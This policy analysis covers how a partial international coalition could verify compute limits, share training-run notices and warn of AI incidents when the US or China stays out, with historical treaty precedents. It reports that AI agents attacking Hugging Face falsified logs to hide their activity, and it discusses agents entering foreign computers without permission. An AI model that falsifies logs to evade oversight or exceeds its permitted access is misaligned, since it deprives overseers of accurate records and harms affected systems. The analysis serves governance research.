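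The low rating for weapons applies to Trump and Xi's November understanding on military AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the devices in Aarne and Petrie's race model, would put a small "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip. The processor would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, count FLOP and produce a signed record. It could also block a forbidden job. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign valid records.

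Rival states would have to trust the device itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that they design it together, or that each side supplies its own processor and the device locks if the two disagree. Inspectors would watch the factories and take a random sample of finished devices apart. If they tested one in 1,000, their chance of finding at least one of n compromised devices would be:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of sampling at least one compromised device is only about 10 per cent if 100 are compromised, but 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. Sampling is therefore more useful for enforcing a limit on large runs, which need thousands of chips, than for stopping small violations.

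Ansari rates these devices as needing research. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough of the chips in use, a total wait of five and a half to eight years. MIRI thinks that fitting security devices to existing chips could take only one or two years once the designs are ready, if members have already tracked the chips.

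If the United States stayed out of the coalition, it could forbid its chip designers to build in the guarantees. Members would then have to add devices to their own networks, as in the Oxford scheme. A coalition that wanted to start within a year would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras and seals.

### What members can learn about an outsider

States call their satellites, signals collection and other intelligence "national technical means" when they use them to check on one another. Members of the MIRI draft would promise not to interfere with each other's means or deliberately hide things from them, but an outsider would have made no such promise. Each kind of evidence has a different gap:

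| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and new construction | What the chips are running |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips a site could run | Whether the power goes to AI |
| Chip sales | Who bought chips, and about how many | Where the chips are now |
| Published models | The least an outsider can do | Models it has kept to itself |
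| Staff movements | That a project is growing | What the staff are working on |
| Whistleblowers | A project's purpose and plans | Anything, if nobody comes forward |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. In the study it relies on, software found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The paper also says that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

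How well members can watch an outsider therefore depends on the size of run they are worried about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, and with the chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a run that lasts 90 days would need:

| Size of run | H100s | Power | Could satellites find the site? |
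|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | Unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW | Not reliably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 42 MW | Probably, unless hidden |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 420 MW | Almost certainly |

Newer chips need less power for the same work, so the sites may be smaller than this. Members that adopted MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could check each other by inspection, but could not tell from satellite images whether an outsider was exceeding it. They would have a much better chance of detecting an outsider exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

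Finding a large site does not prove that a model is being trained there. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most of them do other work. Some cryptocurrency mines in the United States are as large as 500 megawatts.

Sales records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unexplained. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific data centres, though it looked only for the largest centres.

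An outsider's published models are the easiest evidence to test. Members can measure what a model does and, if its weights are open, count its parameters. If the developer also states how many tokens the model was trained on, members can estimate the training compute. But a model may be published months after its training ended, and the outsider may have a better one it hasn't released.

Research leaves fewer traces than construction. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few of them. The paper suggests looking for payments that indicate hiring or chip rental, and talking to researchers and people close to them.

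### What a 36 per cent suspicion justifies

Suppose members think there is a 10 per cent chance that an outsider has begun a very large training run. They then observe new cooling equipment and a sharp rise in power use, and judge these signs five times likelier if the run is real than if it is not. The new probability follows from a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the run is real

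The old odds of a run are 1 to 9, and the signs multiply them by five, so the new odds are 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. The probability is not higher because false alarms outnumber real ones. If 10 of 100 such situations involve a run, and the signs appear in half of those 10 and in a tenth of the other 90, members will see the signs 14 times, and only 5 of those cases will be real.

More evidence helps if it is independent. A wave of hiring that was three times as likely during a run as at other times would raise the probability to 63 per cent. But a new data centre for ordinary chatbots would also explain the cooling, the power and the hiring, and in that case the hiring adds little.

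A search that finds no training run is strong evidence that there isn't one only if it would probably have detected one. Suppose members think there is a 10 per cent chance that an outsider is conducting a run. Finding nothing lowers that to about 2 per cent if their satellites would detect a run 80 per cent of the time, but only to about 8 per cent if they would detect it 20 per cent of the time.

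Whether 36 per cent is enough depends on the response. Acting is worthwhile when the probability is greater than:

harm if there is no run ÷ (harm if there is no run + benefit if there is one)

With illustrative values, the steps open to members need very different levels of confidence:

| Step | Harm if there is no run | Benefit if there is | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and take more images | 1 | 20 | 5% |
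| Prepare to restart members' own training | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Suspend the compute limit | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Attack the data centre | 100 | 20 | 83% |

On these values, a 36 per cent suspicion justifies questions, closer observation and preparations to restart, but not suspending the limit, which might start a race over a false alarm. It is far too low to justify an attack. A government that valued preventing the run at 1,000 instead of 20 would attack at 9 per cent, so members that disagree about the danger will also disagree about what the same evidence justifies. They may also start with different levels of suspicion, and signs that raise one member's from 10 to 36 per cent would raise another's from 2 to 9.

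Members can reduce these disputes by deciding in advance which signs lead to which response. Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree on early warning signs, such as an unusual rise in compute or AI doing more of its own research, and slow down when those signs appear. A coalition could draw up a similar list for an outsider without its consent, though members would see much less of what happens inside the outsider's laboratories.

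### Checks that change with participation

A state that admits inspectors gives up some secrecy and in return learns what the other members are doing. But states without frontier developers gain little from examining each other's training code. If inspections begin when the United States joins, as in the staged treaty above, they could start with chip counts and total compute. The neutral data centre and continuous checks on how chips are used could wait until China joins too. Harack and colleagues likewise treat the pace of introducing verification and the certainty required as matters for negotiation.

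Watching the outsider requires shared intelligence, which agencies are reluctant to provide because it can expose their sources. The MIRI draft would set up an office to receive it in confidence and suggests borrowing the "third party rule", under which recipients need the supplying agency's permission to pass information on. The IAEA has used intelligence from member states, which led it to ask for a special inspection in North Korea. But conclusions without sources can mislead. In 2003 the United States and Britain justified the invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Members should therefore ask for information they can check themselves, such as a location that commercial satellites can photograph.

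Some of MIRI's rules would need to change if a superpower stayed out. Its draft gives the United States and China unfiltered access to everything the agreement's technical body learns. In a partial agreement, that right should depend on membership and end when a state leaves. The draft also encourages members to help watch non-members, but doesn't require it. A coalition facing a powerful outsider could require it of members that have satellites.

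An outsider might reject the compute limit but let inspectors count its chips. Members could then offer it the same number of visits to comparable sites of their own, and share their chip counts but not their training data. Taiwan's nuclear inspections are a precedent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate.

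A state that joins late poses a particular problem because it has been free to accumulate chips without supervision. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed two years later that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA had to reconstruct the programme's history from records, visits and interviews. An AI agreement could set out a procedure for late joiners in advance. The MIRI draft suggests that members declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. Inspectors would compare the new member's declaration with delivery records and earlier intelligence, and it would get access to other members' sensitive information only after the inspectors had finished.

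### Secrets that members share and an outsider keeps

Members of a partial agreement disclose information to one another, while an outsider discloses nothing and may steal what they share. A register of data centres would help the outsider choose targets for sabotage, and stolen code or models would help it catch up. In Gan's example, a theft that closed half the gap on the first day would cut the catch-up time from twelve months to about eight.

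How serious this objection is depends on what members disclose. The largest data centres are already visible from space, and their owners often publicize them, so confirming their location and number of chips reveals little. Training code and model weights are much more valuable. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training site, and it allows more automated checks and less physical access at military and intelligence sites. These limits protect secrets but make inspections less thorough, and other members may suspect that the most important training runs are taking place at the military and intelligence sites.

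The Oxford scheme is meant to reduce this conflict by letting only the result of a check leave the neutral data centre. Until such a data centre exists and has survived serious attempts to break into it, a coalition facing a capable outsider has good reason to use only chip counts, power measurements and supervised visits. These could support a limit on total compute, but not detailed rules about how members train their models.

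An outsider can spy on states whether or not they join an agreement, so forgoing inspections would not guarantee secrecy. Joining adds the risk that a fellow member is careless with secrets or later leaves. Members can limit this risk by keeping inspectors' detailed records at the inspected site and giving the coalition only the findings, so that a state that withdraws takes few of the others' secrets with it.

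## Compute reports and notifications with major states missing

States that cannot agree on a compute limit can still tell one another about large training runs and serious accidents. Unlike a limit, the reports governments receive stay useful when a leading developer does not take part.

Reporting also burdens a state far less than stopping does. In Barrett's ten-state example, a state that restrained itself lost 3.5 and gave every state a benefit of 1, so no state would act alone. Suppose instead that a state loses 0.2 in staff time and secrecy by reporting, and that its report gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.5. Each state then gains by reporting, regardless of what the others do, and the duty to report can begin with the first ratification. This works only if the reporting state benefits too, as it does when its warning keeps another government from mistaking an accident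 for an attack. A detailed account of a training method, however, mostly helps its readers.

Those readers may include a rival that discloses nothing in return. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, warned in November that anyone in talks with China should "be very aware of what information you are able to expect in return", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI has commercial reasons to prefer secrecy, but the problem is real and grows with the number of recipients. Suppose sharing a technical detail brings the coalition a benefit of 10, but a leak to an outsider would do it 30 in harm. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below one in three. If each recipient has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the detail, the combined chance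 is 30 per cent with seven recipients and 34 per cent with eight. The coalition could still safely disclose to everyone that a run exists.

### Duties that already apply to developers

Three laws already require developers to disclose something about large models, or soon will:

| | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of these duties | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
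| Trigger | A model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the developer learns that it will | Release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or a critical safety incident | Much the same as in California |
| Content | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | On release, intended uses and, from large companies, risk assessments; after an incident, a short description | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the company |
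| Deadline | Two weeks | On release; 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | On release; 72 hours for an incident |
| Recipient | European Commission | The public; for incidents, the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; for incidents, a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | Covered in principle, wherever they are based | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |

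Only the European duty is triggered by the size of a training run. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. Early estimates matter because a developer with 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in three days. If it waited until then and took the full two weeks allowed to send its notice, it could add another 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

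The AI Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives them 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

California's law does not require companies to notify the state of a training run, so a company can train a model for months and then publish its report on the day of release. But companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, including some unreleased ones.

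The United States nearly required companies to give more warning. President Biden ordered reporting in 2023, and in September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American companies report quarterly. They would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP planned for the next six months, and any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule. Federal testing of advanced models is now voluntary, so the US government could not promise a treaty partner regular notice of private runs without new domestic rules.

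### When a developer's home state joins nothing

Europe can require an American or Chinese developer to report even if neither government signs an AI agreement. Whether it must do so depends on where it offers its model and how much compute it used:

| Example | EU duties | California duties |
|---|---|---|
| American chatbot sold worldwide, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Notice of the model and serious incidents | Release report and critical incidents |
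| Chinese model offered in Europe and California, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of the model and serious incidents | None |
| Model that a large Californian company uses only internally, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Risk summaries and critical incidents |
| Chinese model offered only in China, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | None |

Efficient models can fall below all of these thresholds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its main run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The Commission can designate a model below its threshold as equally risky, but only if it knows the model exists.

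A foreign developer might also ignore the duty. The Commission's power to impose fines and order withdrawals gives a company that sells in Europe a reason to comply. A developer that releases free model weights from abroad has less reason to, and people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them after the Commission orders the model withdrawn.

Under these laws, regulators receive information but have no general duty to pass it to foreign governments. The Commission publishes a list of the riskiest class of models but protects business secrets. An international agreement could let regulators exchange the information they already collect. Members without such a law would need one so that they have information to share.

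### Missile launches as a precedent

Missile launches pose a similar problem, since a government that sees an unexpected launch may think it is under attack. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a political agreement from 2002, more than 140 participating states are expected to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. Each notice includes the general class of missile or rocket and the launch window, area and planned direction. Austria runs the contact point that distributes the notices. China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea have not joined.

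Several of the most important pairs of rivals have separate agreements:

| States | Date | What they announce |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, now Russia | 1988 | Launches of strategic missiles, at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch and impact areas |
| India and Pakistan | 2005 | Tests of ballistic missiles, at least three days before the launch window opens |
| Russia and China | 2009, extended in 2020 | Certain launches of long-range missiles and space rockets |

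The agreements with China and Pakistan partly make up for those countries' absence from the Code, because they provide warning to the neighbour most likely to misread a launch. Launch-notice agreements can also outlast limits on weapons. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

A bilateral notice does not inform other states. The United States and China have no agreement to notify each other of missile launches, but China gave Washington some warning before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The Pentagon welcomed the warning and asked for a regular arrangement. Japan's government said China had not notified it. Connecting every pair among ten states would take 45 bilateral agreements, whereas a common contact point would need only ten links.

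An agreement about planned launches may also be useless in an accident. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, so it did not apply, and India did not publicly explain the accident until two days later. Even a timely notice may not reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia's foreign ministry about a research rocket weeks before its launch in January 1995, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who raised an alarm about a possible nuclear attack. An AI agreement therefore needs a separate duty to warn of accidents, and the warning has to reach people who can act on it.

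Partial participation also caused trouble inside the Code. Russia suspended its launch notices in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The suspension denied Russia's notices to all the other participants, including those that had kept their promises. The United States began sending notices in 2010, for most of its launches.

### The channel between the United States and China

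The United States and China have now promised to warn each other about AI, though they have no such promise about missiles. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led official talks in September 2026 as part of trade consultations. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the talks beforehand as the first devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive.

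American officials were the first to announce a US-China channel for AI incidents. On 24 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm an emergency line that Bessent had described, and the ministry's spokesman referred the question to other departments, according to 第一财经's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel after Trump and Xi had met. Their nearly identical statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

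The quoted statements do not define an incident, set a deadline or name the offices on each side. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the definition and the staffing are the questions that matter. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster says the two sides would have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also argues that without notifications nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop.

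VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes American specialists' views on which incidents the two countries might report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied files from a Chinese ministry without damaging anything would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's, although Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for espionage. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

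Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November 2025. American duties are slower and narrower. California allows 15 days unless lives are in danger, and its definition of a loss of control requires death or injury. An agent's intrusion into a foreign database might therefore not count as a critical incident there, even if it caused a diplomatic crisis. The law lets California pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but Washington would need to require broader and faster reporting to make the channel reliable.

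The next formal session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Before Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, in remarks reported by Reuters, Bessent discussed human control of military decisions but did not mention the channel. Neither government appears to have published an account of the 27 November session. Nor had either said whether the channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*.

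A working channel could still reduce the serious danger that one government mistakes an intrusion by AI agents for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that it is unclear how either government would now assure the other that it was not. But the channel would not warn other countries. The Brussels Times' columnist expects the two powers to manage their incidents bilaterally and leave Europe out. Australia, whose health database an American agent entered, would not be included either. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, has proposed a hotline between Western countries and China, which would fill part of this gap.

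### A clause in three tiers

Drafters can avoid choosing between openness and secrecy by sending different information to different recipients. A sample clause, with illustrative numbers, might read:

1. *Public notice.* Each member shall publish a notice of every training run on its territory that the developer expects to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, no later than 14 days after the run begins. The notice shall name the developer and the country where the run takes place, and state whether the run will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.
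2. *Details for members.* Within the same 14 days, the member shall give the agreement's secretariat the site, the number and type of chips, the planned FLOP, the expected end date and the planned safety tests. The secretariat shall share each kind of detail only with members that provide it themselves. It shall not collect training code, model weights or descriptions of training methods.
3. *Incident warnings.* A member that learns that an AI system on its territory has escaped its operator's control, or has entered computers in another state without permission, shall warn every affected state within 24 hours, whether or not that state is a member. If the danger may spread, it shall warn all states. The warning shall describe the effects, say whether the member believes they were intended, and name an official who can answer questions at any hour. It shall leave out anything that would help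 someone repeat the incident.

First-tier notice comes after a run starts because an outsider might use advance notice to hurry its own run. The notice also omits the run's exact size, which might reveal how much compute the developer can spare. In the third tier, the 24 hours start when the government learns of the incident, so the tier depends on domestic law to make companies report quickly. Companies may themselves find out late. VOA reports that in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents built with OpenAI's models falsified logs to hide their activity.

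When a major state joins, leaves or answers only in part, the tiers change in different ways:

| Change | Public notice | Details for members | Incident warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major state joins | The public record covers its runs | It receives others' details after filing its own | It takes on the duty to warn others |
| It leaves | Members keep publishing and estimate its runs from outside | It receives nothing new | Members keep warning it |
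| It answers only in part | The secretariat publishes a list of the missing notices | It receives only the kinds of detail it provides | Members still warn it in full |

A new member should report its current training runs before it receives details of other members' runs. Otherwise it could read their reports and leave without sharing its own. A state that leaves later keeps what it has learned, but that information soon goes out of date if reports cover only current runs. This is a reason not to copy the abandoned American rule, which would have required companies to report plans up to six months ahead.

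Partial reports are easiest to handle in the second tier. If a major state reports its chips and sites but not its planned FLOP, end dates or safety tests, it would receive two of the five kinds of detail about other members' runs and could get the rest by reporting more. Members that badly want its chip count may be tempted to give it everything in return, but that would remove its reason to report more. A state could also report civilian runs in full and leave out military ones. The secretariat would need to record that exclusion so that other members don't take the absence of military reports as proof that there are no military runs.

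Members cannot use the first tier to bargain in this way, because they cannot hide a public notice from a single state. If they stopped publishing to punish an outsider, they would also deprive each other and the public of the notices, as Russia deprived its fellow participants in 2008.

A state should keep sending warnings even when the other state sends none, because they also protect the sender. If an American AI agent enters a Chinese power grid by accident, the United States has as much interest as China in preventing retaliation. An outsider could abuse the system by calling a deliberate attack an accident, so members would check its warning before accepting it. They could ask the outsider to shut down the agent and identify the accounts it used, which would help them stop the intrusion even if they never learned whether it was deliberate.

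## Changing compute limits when outsiders or algorithms advance

Once a compute limit is in force, developers find better training methods, so a run of the same size produces a more capable model, which is a reason to lower the limit. But an outsider's models may also improve, and there is then a case for raising the limit because members lose more by complying.

Members would set very different compute limits depending on whether they were responding to better algorithms or to an outsider's larger training runs. Suppose members and an outsider all train at 10²⁴ FLOP when an agreement begins, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. To keep their models at the same capability for two years, members would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Meanwhile, the outsider might increase the compute it uses per run fivefold each year, the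 growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the largest training runs. To match the outsider's compute after two years, members would have to raise the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 225 times the lower figure.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

A simple formula gives the limit that holds capability constant:

new limit = old limit ÷ (yearly gain)^years

The yearly gain is the factor by which the compute needed for the same result shrinks in a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that puts it at roughly 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table applies some of these rates to the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that MIRI would leave unregistered, would take to reach the new limit.

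| Yearly gain | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the two-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 50 days |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 12 hours |

Six is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, which showed how much capability extra compute buys. They then credited better algorithms with the improvement that extra compute could not explain:

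yearly gain = e^(b ÷ k) = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Here b is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute, and k is the rise from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7). The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only three families of models. One family implies a yearly gain of a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

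Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that algorithms for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP may have become only 20 times as efficient in a decade, whereas an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the gain at larger scales came from a single change, the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer design behind today's language models. A limit that fell by the same factor every year could therefore be too strict for several years and then suddenly too loose.

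If members lower the compute limit at the wrong rate, the error grows quickly. If they lowered it threefold a year while algorithmic efficiency rose 20-fold a year, the limit would be 44 times too high after two years. If they lowered it sixfold a year while efficiency only doubled each year, the limit would be nine times too low after two years and would forbid many runs that members had meant to allow.

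Members could instead test models and adjust the limit based on the results, as Article XIII of the MIRI draft allows. *DeepSeek-R1*, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match it with 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months. With sixfold annual gains, that would take about nine months. A training run within MIRI's limit may therefore already be able to produce a model of that quality. Tests would show whether it can, but they would not reveal methods that an outsider keeps secret.

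Lowering the limit also makes it harder to enforce, because smaller groups of chips can then break it. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Today, 16 H100s need five years to reach MIRI's limit. To keep that five-year margin after two years of algorithmic progress, members would have to reduce the largest unregistered group to about two H100s if algorithms improve threefold a year, or to less than half of one H100 if they improve sixfold. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computer hardware, so members might have to register groups of just a few home computers.

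### Why members cannot stop the gains by themselves

The MIRI draft would forbid or control research that greatly reduces the compute needed for training, but these restrictions would bind only members. If an outsider publishes a better method, developers in member states can use it for runs below the limit. Even if the restrictions halved the pace of progress, so that a threefold gain in training efficiency took two years instead of one, the limit would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in those two years.

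Chip controls may also slow an outsider's research on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test new methods, some of which require training large models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a state with little compute would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage in chips. This is less reassuring if the outsider is the United States or China. Both have plenty of compute and could keep improving algorithms for years, and faster than in the past if AI takes over more of the research.

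### How members of a naval treaty raised their limits

The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 allowed its members to raise a limit because of an outsider. Earlier treaties had limited Japan to a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States. Japan asked for an equal limit and left the London conference when the others refused. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that the remaining powers then had to choose between quitting and negotiating whatever treaty was still possible. He thought the new treaty's flexibility might help it last, because rigidity had led to the denunciation of the Washington Treaty of 1922.

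The United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without Japan or Italy. It did not limit total fleet size, but it limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches in calibre. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers in the earlier Washington Naval Treaty had not accepted the lower figure by 1 April 1937.

Under Article 25, the escalator clause, if a state outside the treaty later authorized, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits, each member could depart from those limits as far as it thought its own security required. It first had to tell the other members what it planned and why. The members would then consult on how to keep the departures small, and after three months each was free to act unless they had agreed otherwise.

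Members used both provisions:

| | Maximum size | Maximum gun calibre |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty as signed, March 1936 | 35,000 tons | 14 inches |
| From April 1937 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| From 30 June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Japan's *Yamato*, as built | About 63,000 tons | 18.1 inches |

Japan declined the 14-inch limit on 27 March 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the record of the British Parliament. In June, the US State Department asked the other naval powers to keep to it anyway. Japan refused again, and in July the United States announced 16-inch guns for two new battleships, according to the newspaper report *Mounting Big Guns*. Britain had already designed the first two ships of its *King George V* class for 14-inch guns, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. Because Britain had kept to the stricter limit early, it ended up with smaller guns than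 the new limit allowed.

Japan began building the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, according to Navypedia's *Yamato battleships*. Three months later the members asked Japan for explicit assurances that reports of oversized ships were unfounded (Hansard, 1938). Japan answered that withholding information did not prove it was building such ships, according to the newspaper report *Details Refused*. Around 1 April the members invoked the escalator clause.

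Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted in a telegram that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but he still wanted complete freedom over the size and guns of American battleships. Britain and France wanted a new ceiling. Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, reported the British argument that even a high ceiling was better than none. France feared that without one the competition would spread to other European navies and to smaller ships. The United States eventually accepted a limit of 45,000 tons, but Hull made clear that the alternative was no limit at all.

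### Whether the clause saved the treaty

The escalator clause kept the members talking and exchanging building plans. It also left them with a size limit, and the gun limit stayed at 16 inches. Germany accepted the new size limit in a parallel agreement with Britain. Italy acceded in December 1938, according to the record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). Members would probably have lost some of this if leaving had been their only way to respond to Japan.

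The clause preserved the treaty's procedures, but the new limit did little to restrain the size of the members' largest ships. The United States had chosen the limit of 45,000 tons after studying its own needs, and it later built its *Iowa* class at about that size. Britain had wanted a lower limit and said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard. War began in Europe 14 months after the new limit was set, so nobody knows whether the members would have kept to it for long.

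Members of an AI agreement would have less time to respond than the naval treaty's members had. Japan took just over four years to complete the *Yamato*, and the treaty's members raised their limit less than eight months after construction began. They took nearly five months to get from their first joint question to Japan to the new agreement. An outsider with 320,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If a coalition first questioned the outsider when the run began and then took as long as the treaty's members did, it would agree on a response about two months after the run ended. It would do better to respond to the construction of a large data centre, which satellites can often detect before training begins.

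### Who may change a limit and how fast

A unanimity rule protects each member from changes it dislikes, but it also lets any member block a necessary one. In the MIRI draft, fundamental changes need the consensus of the Executive Council, and a conference would review the agreement every three years. If members adjusted the compute limit only at that conference, algorithmic progress could make the limit 27 times looser between meetings if efficiency rose threefold a year, or 216 times looser if it rose sixfold a year.

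If the parties to the Montreal Protocol fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers by a two-thirds vote. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. The change also binds parties that voted against it. It takes about a year, because members get six months' notice of a proposal and normally another six months before it takes effect.

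Weighting votes by compute would restore the largest member's veto. Under the rough shares used earlier, the United States would hold about 88 per cent of the compute in a coalition of every state except China. If a majority had to include half of the coalition's compute, the other members could not change the limit without the United States. Without that condition, they could outvote the United States, but it might then leave.

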